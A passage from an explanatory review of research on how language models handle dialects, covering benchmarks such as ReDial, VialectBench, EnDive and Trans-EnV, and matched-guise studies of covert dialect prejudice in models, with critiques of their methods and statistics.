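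### What else the speakers changed

Some of the samples that Lin and colleagues print differ in more than dialect. In a coding sample, the AAE version has more than twice as many words as the SAE version. The writer added phrases such as "feel me?" and explained why one example returns False and the other True, which the SAE version doesn't explain. The extra length could make the task harder, but the explanation could make it easier.

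In a logic sample, the SAE premise is that bears in zoos "are not wild", while the AAE premise is that they "ain't considered wild". A second premise is that some bears live in zoos, and the question is whether it follows that not all bears are wild. This follows from the SAE premises but, strictly speaking, not from the AAE ones, because a bear could be wild without being considered wild.

Lin and colleagues also cite a maths problem as evidence that dialect confuses GPT-4o. A man sells 4 fewer boxes of apple pie on Saturday than on Sunday, and the AAE version adds that on Sunday he sold "15 more boxes of apple pie". GPT-4o took this to mean 15 more than on Saturday and ran into a contradiction. The team treats that as a misreading, since the intended number was 15 boxes in total, but the AAE text includes the word *more*, so the mistake seems to lie in the rewrite. It's impossible to tell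 from a handful of samples how common such errors are, but these passed every check.

The speakers rewrote the instructions as well as the questions. For example, the SAE instruction to "encode" the answer in a pair of tags became "wrap it up" in AAE. GPT-4o misread an AAE instruction to name a function "python_function" as a general remark. If the automatic tests call the function by that name, correct code under any other name fails, and the benchmark counts a naming error as a reasoning failure.

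Results for Llama-3.1-70B suggest that the wording of a prompt can greatly affect scores. With the plain prompt, the model solved 68% of the SAE versions of problems from GSM8K, a set of school maths questions, and 92% of the AAE versions. The model probably doesn't understand AAE better, though. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised its SAE score to 86.7% and barely changed its AAE score, so perhaps the AAE wording had already led it to show its working.

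### The 2026 rerun

*The Dialect Tax* (August 2026) reran ReDial on GPT-5.5 and seven other models. This time the plain prompt included an explicit instruction to answer without reasoning.

| Model, August 2026 | SAE, no reasoning | AAE, no reasoning | SAE, step by step | AAE, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 63.3 | 59.6 | 91.1 | 88.0 |
| GPT-5.5 Mini | 57.2 | 53.2 | 90.1 | 86.7 |
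| Llama-3.1-70B | 54.0 | 51.0 | 73.7 | 69.3 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 51.2 | 49.2 | 66.7 | 65.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 41.5 | 36.2 | 55.9 | 50.2 |

All eight models did worse in AAE. With step-by-step reasoning, the gaps ranged from 1.5 points for Qwen-3-8B to 5.7 for Llama-3.1-8B.

GPT-5.5's gap of 3.1 points means it gave nearly a third more wrong answers in AAE than in SAE. The percentages for the separate tasks imply about 154 wrong answers out of 1,200 in AAE and 117 in SAE. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance. At most 117 + 154 = 271 questions could have been answered correctly in one dialect and wrongly in the other, so McNemar's χ² must be at least 37² / 271, or about 5.1, which is significant at the 5% level. The result might still miss the stricter threshold that applies when a study tests many models at once.

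The rerun doesn't show that the gap has shrunk since GPT-4o's 11.6 points, because the test and its scoring changed. The rerun leaves out 16 duplicate questions and requires planning answers to be given in seconds, which makes that task harder. Its overall score weights the four tasks equally, whereas Lin and colleagues weighted each question equally. Llama-3.1-70B was tested on both versions. Without step-by-step reasoning, its gap was 6.4 points in 2024 and 2.9 in 2026, though the model hadn't changed. With step-by-step reasoning, its gap was 4.9 points in 2024 and 4.4 in 2026. GPT-4o's gap with step-by-step reasoning was 4.3 points, close to GPT-5.5's 3.1, and o1-preview's was already down to 2.6 in late 2024.

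GPT-5 Mini corrected the grammar of some of the maths problems, but the AAE speakers had worked from the uncorrected wording. If only the SAE versions were corrected, the comparison became less fair to dialect, which could have widened the gap. The rerun was too early to include models released since autumn 2026.

### VialectBench: one question in six regional dialects

*How Robust Are LLMs to Vietnamese Dialects?* (Tran, Chau and colleagues, 2026) compares six dialects with standard Vietnamese, which is close to the Northern variety. People from six regions rewrote each of 400 standard Vietnamese items, giving 2,400 rewrites. The benchmark, VialectBench, has four tasks: recognising the emotion in a social media post, judging whether one statement follows from another, finding the answer to a question in a passage, and answering multiple-choice questions about a passage.

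The writers were native speakers or long-term residents of their region, and had to pass a trial round. Two reviewers checked every rewrite. They rated 72.1% as fully preserving the meaning, 21.4% as partly preserving it and 6.5% as not preserving it. They rated only 58.4% as fully authentic examples of the dialect. Tran and colleagues had a procedure for settling disagreements, but they don't report how many faulty rewrites it corrected. If the 6.5% that did not preserve the meaning all stayed in, the correct answer may have changed for about 156 items, which could explain a loss of a few points.

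The ten models tested lost 2.82 points on average. The strongest, an August 2024 version of GPT-4o, lost only about 1 point, while Qwen2.5-3B lost 10.4 points in its worst region. Losses also varied widely between regions. In the table, perplexity measures how poorly a language model, here the small Qwen2.5-0.5B, predicts a text. A ratio of 2 means that the dialect version had twice the perplexity of the standard one.

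| Region | Perplexity ratio | Average loss in points |
|---|---|---|
| Northern | 0.93 | −0.4 (a gain) |
| Southern | 1.49 | 1.8 |
| South-Central | 1.90 | 2.4 |
| North-Central I (Thanh Hoa) | 1.91 | 2.2 |
| North-Central II (Nghe An, Ha Tinh) | 2.73 | 4.7 |
| North-Central III (Quang Binh to Hue) | 3.33 | 6.2 |

The losses rise almost in step with perplexity. Length can't explain this, since the rewrites in every region were within 2% of the originals' length. The pattern fits the idea that models do worse on forms they have rarely seen, although mistakes in a rewrite would also raise its perplexity. Ratings of how well each region's rewrites keep the original meaning would help to distinguish the two explanations.

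Tran and colleagues also report a harmful-flip rate, the percentage of items that a model got right in standard Vietnamese but wrong in dialect. This rate averaged 6.54% for the four Central regions, while the average loss in score there was about 3.9 points. The flip rate is higher mainly because it leaves out the items that went from wrong to right. The two figures aren't exactly comparable, because the team scored questions about a passage by partial overlap with the right answer but counted flips by exact match.

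Scores fell most on finding answers in a passage, by an average of 5.2 points. Only the question was in dialect, so as with Multi-VALUE's reading test, some of the loss may come from the mismatch between question and passage. The smallest loss, 1.45 points, was on judging whether one statement follows from another. But on that task Qwen2.5-0.5B scored exactly 33% in all seven versions, about what guessing among three labels would give, and dialect can't lower the score of a model that is already guessing.

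However, Tran and colleagues deliberately picked items with many words that vary by region, so ordinary questions would probably show a smaller gap.

### Not knowing the words

Accuracy alone doesn't show whether a model got a dialect question wrong because it didn't know the words or because it failed at the task despite knowing them. Bui, Mager and colleagues (2026) tested word knowledge by itself in *Meenz bleibt Meenz, but Large Language Models Do Not Speak Its Dialect*. They digitised a 1966 dictionary of the dialect of Mainz, a city in western Germany, which gave them 2,351 words with definitions in Standard German. They then asked models to define the words and, in a second experiment, to produce each word from its definition.

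Llama-3.3-70B was the best model at defining words, with 6.27% right, and GPT-OSS-120B was the best at producing them, with 1.51%. On a comparable test of English words, the 12 models averaged 86.89% for definitions, so they could do the task but lacked the vocabulary. Adding worked examples to the prompt raised the best score for definitions only to 9.24%. Knowing Standard German often helps little. For example, *Aaweiderworschd* looks like "worker's sausage" but means a pickled cucumber.

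A model that scores low on this test might still understand a message from someone in Mainz. Bui and colleagues presented the words without context, and a sentence often makes the meaning of an unknown word clear. The dictionary is also 60 years old and the dialect has been losing words, so some speakers today might not know all the tested words either.

Many of the unusual AAE forms in ReDial are respellings or contractions of common words, such as *gon'* and *'em*, which large models have probably seen often. Lin and colleagues asked models to rephrase each question in SAE before answering it. This generally raised scores on both the AAE and SAE questions, but the AAE scores still fell short of those for SAE questions without rephrasing. A cleaner test would be to ask a model what the dialect words in each question mean, then measure the gap between AAE and SAE scores only on questions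 where it explained them all correctly.

### Language models as translators

Language models can rewrite far more text than hired speakers can. *EnDive* (Gupta, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to rewrite items from 12 tests in AAE and in Chicano, Indian, Jamaican and Colloquial Singapore English. The prompt contained only three example translations per dialect, taken from the eWAVE atlas, so GPT-4o had to rely otherwise on what it had learned about the dialect in training. Native speakers rated a sample of 120 translations, and the average score for preserving meaning was at least 6.19 out of 7 for each dialect. These scores are good, but the sample was tiny compared with the full set of roughly 42,000 translations, and a high average can hide a few badly wrong ones.

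The team then removed every translation that was too similar to its SAE source. This makes the benchmark harder by design, but some tests lost most of their problems. In Indian English, only 25 of the 164 problems from one coding test remained. DeepSeek-v3 scored 96% on them, or 24 out of 25. The SAE score beside it is 94.05%, which is impossible in a single run on 25 problems. It must come from other items or from an average over several runs, so readers can't be sure that the two scores cover the same questions.

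DeepSeek-v3's results also contain patterns that are hard to attribute to dialect. One of the 12 tests asks whom a pronoun refers to. With a plain prompt, the model scored about 82% in SAE and about 55% in each of AAE, Chicano, Singapore and Jamaican English. These dialects differ greatly in grammar, so the similar drops suggest a common cause in the rewriting. For example, if GPT-4o changed or dropped the pronoun that the question was about, the item would have no right answer in any dialect. On a coding test, with step-by-step reasoning, the model scored higher in AAE (86.5%) than in SAE (74.3%).

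*Trans-EnV* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) gave the translating model more guidance. For each eWAVE feature, GPT-4 wrote instructions on when it applies and how to apply it. Gemma-2-27B then applied the features to six tests one at a time, and after each step Llama-3.3-70B checked that the meaning had not changed. This produced 18 dialect versions and 20 versions in simulated learner English, for ten first languages at two levels of English proficiency.

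Human annotators judged that only about 84% of the changes the automatic check accepted preserved the meaning. An average item contains about two changes, so if errors are independent, the meaning of roughly 30% of items could have changed. In a separate test, annotators approved 23 of 25 rewrites by Gemma-2-27B, but Lee and colleagues chose those annotators for their academic-level English, not for speaking the dialects.

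The headline result of Trans-EnV, a drop of up to 46.3%, is for learner English, not a dialect. Of the six tests, only WinoGrande shows drops that large. Its items ask a model to choose which of two options fits a gap in a sentence, so guessing would score 50%. On the learner English versions, all seven models averaged less than 50%. Since even strong models did worse than chance, the most likely explanations are that the rewriting damaged the items or that the models often declined to choose. To imitate learners, the model that rewrote the items also replaced difficult words and removed advanced grammar, which can destroy the clue an item depends on. In one maths problem, "Joe has twice as many cars as Robert" became "Joe has twice many car Robert".

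Lee and colleagues report a maximum drop of 12.5% for the dialects. This must be an average over dialects, because Gemini 2.5 Pro fell by 22.8 points on WinoGrande in Newfoundland English, from 91.1% to 68.3%. They also conclude that dialect harms reasoning more than knowledge, with average drops of 4.7% and 1.3%. Most of that difference comes from WinoGrande. The average loss on the maths problems, which also require reasoning, was about 2 points.

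### Linguists' rules combined with model rewriting

*DialectLLM* (Vicinanza et al., 2026) traces some faulty rewrites to rewriting instructions that language models wrote. One set of instructions illustrated a rule about tense by changing "She visited the museum yesterday" to "She has visited the museum". The rule concerns only the verb, but a model that copies the example will also drop time words such as "yesterday". In a logic or planning question, that could remove a fact needed for the answer. Irish annotators also rejected the *thou* in a sentence produced by Trans-EnV's method because it sounded archaic.

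For their own method, Oh and colleagues asked native linguists to re-rate eWAVE's features for nine national varieties, including Irish, Nigerian and Philippine English. Where they couldn't find a linguist, they used three native annotators from different backgrounds. The new ratings agreed with eWAVE's for only 34% of features. The raters also decided which features a chatbot should use in its replies, and excluded up to 90% of them, depending on the dialect. Language models then rewrote invented dialogues using the approved vocabulary, spelling and grammar. Annotators found the results more natural than those of earlier methods in 98.8% of paired comparisons.

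The resulting benchmark, DialectLLM-Bench, tests whether a model can identify the dialect of a dialogue or choose the reply that suits it. It doesn't measure a dialect gap, because a model could answer a Canadian's question perfectly while taking her for an American. In 2026 the best of 17 models averaged about 70% on these tasks, and none averaged 40% for Canadian English. Some dialogues may contain too few clues to the dialect. Canadian spelling mostly follows British usage but keeps the American *-ize*, so a short Canadian text could pass for British or American.

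After training on the dialogues, Qwen3-8B identified the dialect of naturally occurring texts 58.3% of the time, up from 38.9%. This is some evidence that the dialogues contain real dialect features.

### The same maths problems in three benchmarks

ReDial, EnDive and Trans-EnV all include AAE versions of GSM8K problems, so comparing them shows why their gaps can't be ranked. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

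| Benchmark | Author of the AAE version | Model and prompt | SAE | AAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReDial, late 2024 | AAE speakers | Llama-3.1-70B, plain | 68.0 | 92.0 |
| ReDial, late 2024 | AAE speakers | GPT-4o, plain | 93.3 | 94.7 |
| ReDial, late 2024 | AAE speakers | GPT-4o, step by step | 96.7 | 93.3 |
| Trans-EnV, May 2025 | Gemma-2-27B | GPT-4o-mini | 93.0 | 92.0 |
| EnDive, April 2025 | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-v3, step by step | 90.3 | 84.1 |
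| EnDive, April 2025 | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-v3, plain | 89.5 | 60.9 |

The results range from a gain of 24 points to a loss of almost 29, although every row uses the same dialect and source of questions. The rows differ in the models tested, but also in nearly every other respect. ReDial has 150 of these problems and rewords almost every phrase, including the instructions. Trans-EnV's method made about two changes per problem and left about a fifth of the problems unchanged, which pulls the average gap towards zero. EnDive's filter discarded 16% of the AAE versions for being too close to the original, which increases the gap.

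The overall figures are even less comparable, because VialectBench's 2.82 points is an average over ten mostly small models, six regions and four tasks, while Trans-EnV's 46.3% is the worst result on a single test.

A fair comparison of rewriting methods would use the same model, prompt and questions throughout. Lin and colleagues came close when they applied Multi-VALUE's rules to the SAE questions in ReDial and tested five models on the result. For every model except Phi-3-Mini, even the highest density of features lowered scores far less than the speakers' rewriting had. They conclude that speakers use vocabulary and phrasing that the rules miss. That is plausible, but the extra length and the errors in some of the speakers' versions could also have lowered the scores.

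## Matched-guise probes of what models infer about a writer

A model that correctly answers questions written in a dialect may still describe their writers unfavorably. To detect this, researchers compare the model's predictions about the writer of a dialect text with its predictions about the writer of a standard one. They took this method from experiments with human listeners.

### From recorded voices to tweets

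In 1960 the psychologist Wallace Lambert and three colleagues published what is now called the matched-guise test. Bilingual speakers recorded the same passage in English and in French, and listeners rated the voices on various traits without knowing they were hearing each person twice. Each recording is one "guise" of its speaker. Because the speaker and the content stay the same, a difference in the ratings reveals the listeners' attitude to the language. Later researchers ran similar tests with AAE and SAE and found that listeners recognise AAE speakers as Black more often than chance and apply racial stereotypes to them, even when nobody has mentioned race.

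Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) adapted the matched-guise test for language models in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*. They put a text into an unfinished sentence, such as "A person who says '…' tends to be", and recorded the probability the model assigned to each of a list of possible next words, such as *lazy* or *brilliant*. The prompt never mentions race. They used nine such sentences for traits because small changes in wording can shift the probabilities.

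In the matched condition, the texts are the 2,019 tweet pairs that Sophie Groenwold and colleagues had published in 2020. The AAE tweets come from the collection of Blodgett and colleagues, whose statistical model rated each of them at least 99.9% likely to be AAE. If *aᵢ* is the AAE text of pair *i* and *sᵢ* the SAE text, the association score of a trait *x* over *n* pairs is

q(x) = (1/n) Σ log [ p(x | aᵢ) / p(x | sᵢ) ].

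A positive score means the model associates the trait more with AAE than with SAE, and a negative score means the reverse. A word's general frequency cancels out because the formula divides two probabilities of the same word.

Here is an example with invented probabilities for *lazy* and only three pairs.

| Pair | After AAE text | After SAE text | Ratio | Natural log of ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
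| 1 | 0.004 | 0.002 | 2.0 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.003 | 0.002 | 1.5 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 0.020 | 0.025 | 0.8 | −0.22 |

The mean of the last column is 0.29. Undoing the logarithm gives a ratio of 1.34, so *lazy* is on average about a third more probable after the AAE text. It is still improbable in every row.

The unmatched condition uses 2,000 AAE tweets and 2,000 SAE tweets that different people wrote about different things. With no pairs to compare, the formula adds up the probabilities first:

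q(x) = log [ Σ p(x | aᵢ) / Σ p(x | sᵢ) ].

For the six numbers above, it gives log(0.027 / 0.029), or −0.07. The sign has changed because the probabilities in the third row are much larger than the others and dominate both sums. The two conditions can therefore give different results because of the arithmetic, as well as because of what the tweets are about.

### Traits, jobs and verdicts

Hofmann and colleagues tested 12 versions of five models from 2019 to 2023: GPT-2, RoBERTa, T5, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. These models are now outdated, so the results matter mainly as the starting point for later work.

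The trait words come from a survey, first run in 1933, in which American students picked the five adjectives that best described various ethnic groups. Other researchers repeated it in 1951, 1969 and 2012. Only 37 of its 84 adjectives were usable, because the others are not single tokens in every model's vocabulary.

The five adjectives that RoBERTa associated most strongly with AAE were *dirty*, *stupid*, *rude*, *ignorant* and *lazy*. For GPT-4 they were *suspicious*, *aggressive*, *loud*, *rude* and *ignorant*. When the prompt described a person as Black instead of showing a tweet, GPT-4's top five were *passionate*, *intelligent*, *ambitious*, *artistic* and *brilliant*.

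The team also measured how well each model's ranking agreed with the students' choices in each year. Perfect agreement scores 1 and random rankings average 0.16. GPT-3.5 scored 0.47 against the 1933 survey and 0.23 against the 2012 survey. The team concludes that the models' covert stereotypes are closest to the ones Americans held before the civil rights movement.

A simpler explanation for this pattern is that the models tended to rank unfavourable words highest, which would make their rankings agree best with the oldest surveys, where students chose the most insults. The correlation between a word's favourability and its association with AAE was −0.64. The students of 1933 also chose *musical* and *religious*, but neither word is in the covert top five of any of the five models.

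For jobs, the prompt ended with "is a" or similar words, and the candidates were 84 occupations. *Cook*, *soldier* and *guard* were among those most associated with AAE, and *psychologist*, *professor* and *economist* among those most associated with SAE. Across the 65 occupations with a prestige rating, those more closely associated with AAE tended to have lower prestige, and the association accounted for 19% of the variation in prestige. For GPT-3.5 it accounted for only 2%, which is not statistically significant. The team attributes this to the model's strong association of AAE with music and entertainment.

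In the court experiments, the only evidence was a tweet presented as the defendant's statement. The models completed a sentence with *acquitted* or *convicted*. For a defendant who had committed first-degree murder, they chose between *life* and *death*. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the models chose the harsher word. T5 has no figures for convictions because its vocabulary lacks *acquitted* and *convicted*.

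| Model | Convicted, AAE | Convicted, SAE | Death, AAE | Death, SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 67.3 | 63.6 | 39.4 | 29.2 |
| RoBERTa | 72.7 | 60.9 | 33.4 | 30.0 |
| T5 | – | – | 13.1 | 13.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 52.5 | 34.5 | 41.0 | 30.2 |
| GPT-4 | 49.8 | 35.3 | 10.5 | 6.2 |
| All | 68.7 | 62.1 | 27.7 | 22.8 |

The gap almost always runs in the same direction, but its size depends heavily on the texts. Across all models, the gap in convictions was 8.5 points with matched tweets and 2.7 with unmatched ones. The gap in death sentences was instead larger with unmatched tweets, at 8.5 points compared with 3.0 for matched ones.

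### What preference training changed

The contrast between GPT-4's two lists of adjectives suggests that alignment had trained the model to describe Black people favorably without changing its associations with AAE. To test this, Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3, which OpenAI trained without human feedback, with GPT-3.5. They measured stereotype strength, which is the average association score of the adjectives that the 1933 students applied to African Americans minus the average for all other adjectives.

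| Measure | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Overt stereotype strength | 0.135 | −0.119 |
| Covert stereotype strength | 0.153 | 0.187 |
| Favourability of top overt adjectives (−2 to 2) | −0.22 | 1.05 |
| Favourability of top covert adjectives (−2 to 2) | −1.15 | −1.03 |

Only the two overt changes are statistically significant. A covert strength of 0.187 means AAE raises the probability of the stereotypical adjectives by about a fifth relative to other adjectives.

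The tests in this comparison use so few values that they could have missed a moderate change in covert bias. OpenAI also changed more than the feedback between the two models, for example by adding computer code to the training data.

Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning to What?*, avoided the second problem by training the models themselves. They applied three kinds of preference training, DPO, ORPO and RLOO, to the base version of Llama 3 8B. DPO and ORPO both learn directly from chosen and rejected replies, but ORPO needs no frozen reference copy of the model. RLOO is reinforcement learning. The model generates several replies to each prompt, a reward model scores them, and training makes a reply more likely according to how far its score exceeds the average of the others. The data came from a public preference dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness.

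Each trait's association score was plotted against how favourable people consider the trait. For the base model, the fitted curve was U-shaped, because the model associated both very unfavourable and very favourable traits with AAE and neutral ones with SAE. The older models' associations were almost entirely negative. None of the three methods changed the shape of the curve much, and neither did longer training, other preference sets or preference data that GPT-3.5 had translated into AAE.

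In the matched condition, DPO raised the trait scores by 0.175 on average, with a standard deviation of only 0.031. Nearly every trait moved towards AAE by a similar amount, so their order barely changed. The scores for the words *Black* and *White* moved about twice as far and much less evenly, which fits the earlier finding that preference training acts mainly on overt associations. Still, even when the prompt named the group, the top adjectives for African Americans were unfavourable on average in every model the team tested.

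Supervised fine-tuning before DPO reduced the mean score shift in the matched condition to 0.053. Mistral 7B, the other base model, shifted by only 0.044.

It's not surprising that these methods had little effect, because the choice between a more and a less harmful reply seldom depends on the user's dialect. Barnhart and colleagues acknowledge that training on such data wouldn't necessarily remove covert bias. They also updated only a small set of added weights, a method called LoRA that saves compute, so full training might have more effect.

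One of their results suggests that more extensive post-training can change covert associations. Llama 3 Instruct, which Meta had post-trained far more extensively, had a flatter curve in the matched condition than the other versions. The whole curve lay below zero, meaning that nearly all traits were more probable after SAE text, and the team regards this as a new bias. But if AAE text lowers the probability of *brilliant* and *stupid* equally, the model isn't favouring the insult, because some other continuation has become more likely. The measure of stereotype strength subtracts one group of adjectives from another, so a flat curve would count as almost no bias at any height. The experiments therefore show that modest preference training leaves covert associations nearly unchanged, but not that all post-training does.

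### Naming the dialect

Studies that name the dialect have not reproduced Hofmann and colleagues' finding that models respond more favorably when a prompt names the group. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (Bui, Holtermann and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on seven varieties, including Bavarian, Alemannic and Low German. The study used 350 articles from Wikipedias written in these varieties. GPT-4o translated them into Standard German, and a native speaker corrected the translations.

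Each prompt presents two writers, in random order. In one condition it shows a passage by each, and in the other it only states that one writes Standard German and the other a named dialect. The model then assigns ten adjectives to the two writers. Five stand for a trait that German surveys associate with dialect speakers, such as being uneducated, and five for its opposite. The score is

bias = (share of the dialect writer's adjectives that fit the stereotype) + (share of the standard writer's adjectives that fit the stereotype) − 1.

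If the model assigns only words like *illiterate* to the dialect writer and only words like *scholarly* to the standard writer, the score is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. If it assigns each writer an even mixture of the two kinds, the score is 0.

With dialect passages, GPT-5 Mini scored 1.0 for *uneducated*, the maximum. The task forces a choice between two people, so a model can reach this score with only a slight lean if the lean is the same every time. The score therefore doesn't show that a model considers dialect writers entirely uneducated. Like Cohen's d, it depends on consistency as well as strength.

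In a second task, the model wrote short profiles of the two writers and then recommended, for example, which writer should visit the farmworkers' stall at a careers fair and which the psychiatrists' stall. GPT-5 Mini scored 0.91 on *uneducated*, meaning about 95% of its decisions followed the stereotype. Its score of 0.78 on *rural* less clearly reflects prejudice. German dialects do have more speakers outside the cities, so it may be reasonable to guess that a dialect writer lives in the country, but not that the writer is careless.

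Naming the dialect usually produced more bias than showing it. In the adjective task, 44 of 60 comparisons between the two conditions were significant, and naming gave the higher score in 70% of those 44. In the decision task, 52 were significant, and naming gave the higher score in 88% of those.

Kondapally and colleagues had models rate the Groenwold tweets on 12 traits, and added dialect labels to the texts instead of replacing the texts with labels. The labels reduced the bias of DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.1-8B when each tweet appeared alone, but increased the bias of DeepSeek-V3 and a small GPT-4 model when the two versions of a tweet appeared together.

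The apparent conflict with the earlier result is smaller once the prompts stand next to each other.

| Study | What the prompt names | Dialect text in the labelled prompt? | Effect of naming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hofmann and colleagues | Race | No | Much more favourable than AAE text alone |
| Bui and colleagues | Dialect | No | Usually more bias than dialect text alone |
| Kondapally and colleagues | Dialect | Yes | More bias side by side in two of three models, less in isolation in two of three |

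Training a model not to disparage Black people does not necessarily train it to respect people who write in dialect. On this reading, the training takes effect when a prompt contains particular group names, and a dialect's name may not be among them. A direct test would give the same models the same tweets with a racial label, a dialect label and no label.

### Showing both versions at once

The most striking finding of Kondapally and colleagues concerns the format itself. When the models rated one tweet at a time, the differences were mostly small to moderate, with d between 0.59 and 0.69 for articulation and below 0.2 for determination. Side by side, most of them grew. DeepSeek-V3's values of d rose by 52% on average. Its mean ratings in the side-by-side format without labels, on a scale from 1 to 5, include these:

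| Trait | SAE tweet | AAE tweet |
|---|---|---|
| Articulation | 3.31 | 1.83 |
| Unsophistication | 2.70 | 4.11 |
| Incoherence | 1.84 | 3.24 |
| Laziness | 2.12 | 3.02 |
| Intelligence | 2.89 | 2.30 |
| Determination | 3.03 | 3.00 |

The largest gaps are on traits that describe language itself, and the prompt asks about the content of the tweets rather than their writers, although it labels the two sets of ratings "Person 1" and "Person 2". So a low score for articulation may be closer to a judgement of style than of character. That explanation doesn't fit laziness, where the gap is still 0.9 points.

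Lambert's listeners did not know that they were comparing guises. A side-by-side prompt reveals the manipulation, because the two texts differ only in form and the model still has to fill in 24 scores. A person who noticed this might guess the test's purpose and give equal ratings, or might assume that the experimenter wanted the difference rated. The models' answers fit the second reaction better. The larger gap may therefore reflect how models respond to a request for contrast rather than a stronger prejudice that the single-tweet format had failed to reveal.

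The format is still relevant in practice, because an employer who uses a model to rank applicants asks it for the same kind of comparison. But real applicants don't submit the same text in two dialects, so differences in content would affect the ranking along with differences in form.

The labelled prompt that the team prints puts the SAE tweet first. If that order was fixed, any tendency to favour the first text would also add to the gap. The figures for Llama-3.1-8B need particular caution because it refused to rate 42% of the AAE tweets and 39% of the SAE tweets when they appeared alone, but only 11% of the pairs, so its results in the two formats cover different sets of tweets. Its ratings were also unstable: at most about a quarter of its prompts produced the same score in all five runs.

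The team also tried to remove the bias by training Llama-3.1-8B to give both versions of a tweet the scores it had given the SAE version. This reduced d for half of the traits when the model rated each tweet on its own. When it rated the two versions side by side, the gap shrank for four traits and grew for the other eight.

### What else differs between the tweets

Harvey and colleagues argue that researchers should not use the Groenwold pairs for matched-guise probing. The instructions to crowdworkers described SAE as language for formal contexts, such as professional communication, so the workers made the tweets more formal as well as more standard. Besides correcting the punctuation, they often expanded contractions and softened the tone without being asked.

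Harvey and colleagues found more swear words in over 10% of the AAE versions, but their count leaves out the n-word because the crowdworkers had instructions to replace it. Many AAE speakers use the word neutrally for a man. In one of the five sample pairs that Hofmann and colleagues print, the AAE tweet uses it and the SAE one uses "a guy". Models learn from text in which the word is usually abusive, so in tweets that contain it, a model's reaction to AAE is hard to separate from its reaction to a slur.

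Some of the translations are also wrong. In another printed pair, "I'm finna go to sleep", which means "I'm about to go to sleep", is translated as "I am finally going to sleep".

The objection also applies to most of the later evidence on AAE. Barnhart et al. and Kondapally et al. used the same pairs, as did researchers who measure reward model scores. Harvey et al. wanted realistic text for their audit, so they took its questions from Amazon's published examples instead.

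Harvey and colleagues suggest that a better comparison would be the SAE tweets in Blodgett and colleagues' collection, which people wrote just as casually. Hofmann and colleagues' unmatched condition uses tweets from that collection, and some of its SAE samples contain swearing too. But unlike the matched condition, it doesn't control for topic. Each condition has a flaw that the other lacks, so a result that appears in both is unlikely to come from either flaw alone.

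For the older models, trait scores from the matched and unmatched conditions correlated strongly, at 0.83 for GPT-2 and RoBERTa and 0.70 for T5. For GPT-3.5 the correlation was only 0.19, which is not significant. GPT-3.5 is also the only model trained with human feedback for which the team could make this comparison, because OpenAI did not release enough of GPT-4's probabilities. Average agreement with the 1933 survey was 0.38 in the matched condition and 0.28 in the unmatched one, compared with 0.16 by chance. Hofmann and colleagues infer that matched tweets better expose covert racism, but the extra agreement could equally come from the formality and politeness that the crowdworkers added.

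The most direct answer to Harvey and colleagues comes from an experiment that tests features of AAE one at a time. It uses pairs of short phrases that contain no swearing, emoticons or missing punctuation. One phrase in each pair has the AAE feature, such as "she be drinking", which is paired with "she's usually drinking". The table gives the stereotype strength of each feature, averaged over GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5.

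| AAE feature | Example | Stereotype strength |
|---|---|---|
| Habitual *be* | she be drinking | 0.111 |
| *Finna* | she finna help | 0.070 |
| *Been* for *has been* | she been pulling | 0.062 |
| No *is* or *are* | she parking | 0.058 |
| *Ain't* | she ain't walking | 0.054 |
| *-in* for *-ing* | chattin | 0.049 |
| *Stay* for a strong habit | she stay writing | 0.044 |
| No verb ending | she sing | 0.013 |

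All eight effects are significantly above zero. The comparison phrase for *finna* contains *gonna*, which is also informal, so a difference in formality is unlikely to explain that result. Habitual *be* has the strongest effect, but it is the feature missing from VALUE and Multi-VALUE, so a matched-guise probe built with those tools would leave it out.

The team also used VALUE to insert dialect features into sentences of 10 to 15 words. Stereotype strength was 0.029 for sentences with one feature and 0.069 for those with at least three. This again suggests that the models are responding to the dialect features themselves, though sentences with more changes are also more likely to contain an error introduced by VALUE.

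To check whether the models react this way to any dialect, the team used Multi-VALUE's versions of the CoQA stories. Stereotype strength was 0.029 for AAE, 0.015 for Appalachian English and 0.006 for Indian English, the last not significantly above zero. Multi-VALUE tends to make many changes when it converts text to Indian English, so if the models were reacting to the number of changes, that figure should have been high. But the measure counts only the adjectives that students applied to African Americans in 1933, so the low figure doesn't show that the models have no prejudice against Indian English speakers. The stereotypes about them may be different.

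Next the team damaged the SAE tweets, altering each word with a probability of 25% by changing letters or by adding, removing or replacing words. The damaged tweets produced a stereotype strength of 0.048, against 0.097 for the AAE tweets, even though they were much harder to predict. GPT-2's perplexity was 882 on the damaged tweets and 339 on the AAE tweets. If the models were simply penalising unfamiliar text, the damaged tweets should have produced the higher stereotype strength.

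However, random errors also made the stereotypical adjectives more probable, with half the effect of AAE tweets (0.048 against 0.097), so part of the AAE effect could be a response to text that looks careless. The team argues that random errors sometimes reproduce a real feature of AAE, for instance by deleting *is*. It supports this with an invented error, "he am going", which had no effect (−0.005). This is a better control than random errors because it breaks one rule of SAE consistently, as a dialect feature does.

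These three controls answer much of the criticism for GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5, but only the density test covered GPT-3.5, and none covered GPT-4. The best evidence for newer models comes from Bui and colleagues' work on German. They used Wikipedia articles, which are edited prose, so swearing and emoticons are unlikely to explain the results. When they replaced the dialect passages with Standard German in which each word had a 50% chance of being altered, the bias was weaker for all models on every trait except friendliness. However, GPT-4o translated the standard versions, and models might favour the polish of machine-written text over a volunteer's article.

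**Familiarity.** In *Some Dialects Are More Equal Than Others*, Eida, Dolan and colleagues (2026) used nonsense as a baseline in a different kind of test. They compared two varieties of Egyptian Arabic, the prestigious Cairene and Sa'idi, which Egyptians often stereotype as rural and uneducated. For each sentence they took from a Sa'idi corpus, they made a Cairene version, usually by changing a single feature, and a third version with a meaningless form in the same place. Then they checked which version got the highest probability from each of five models.

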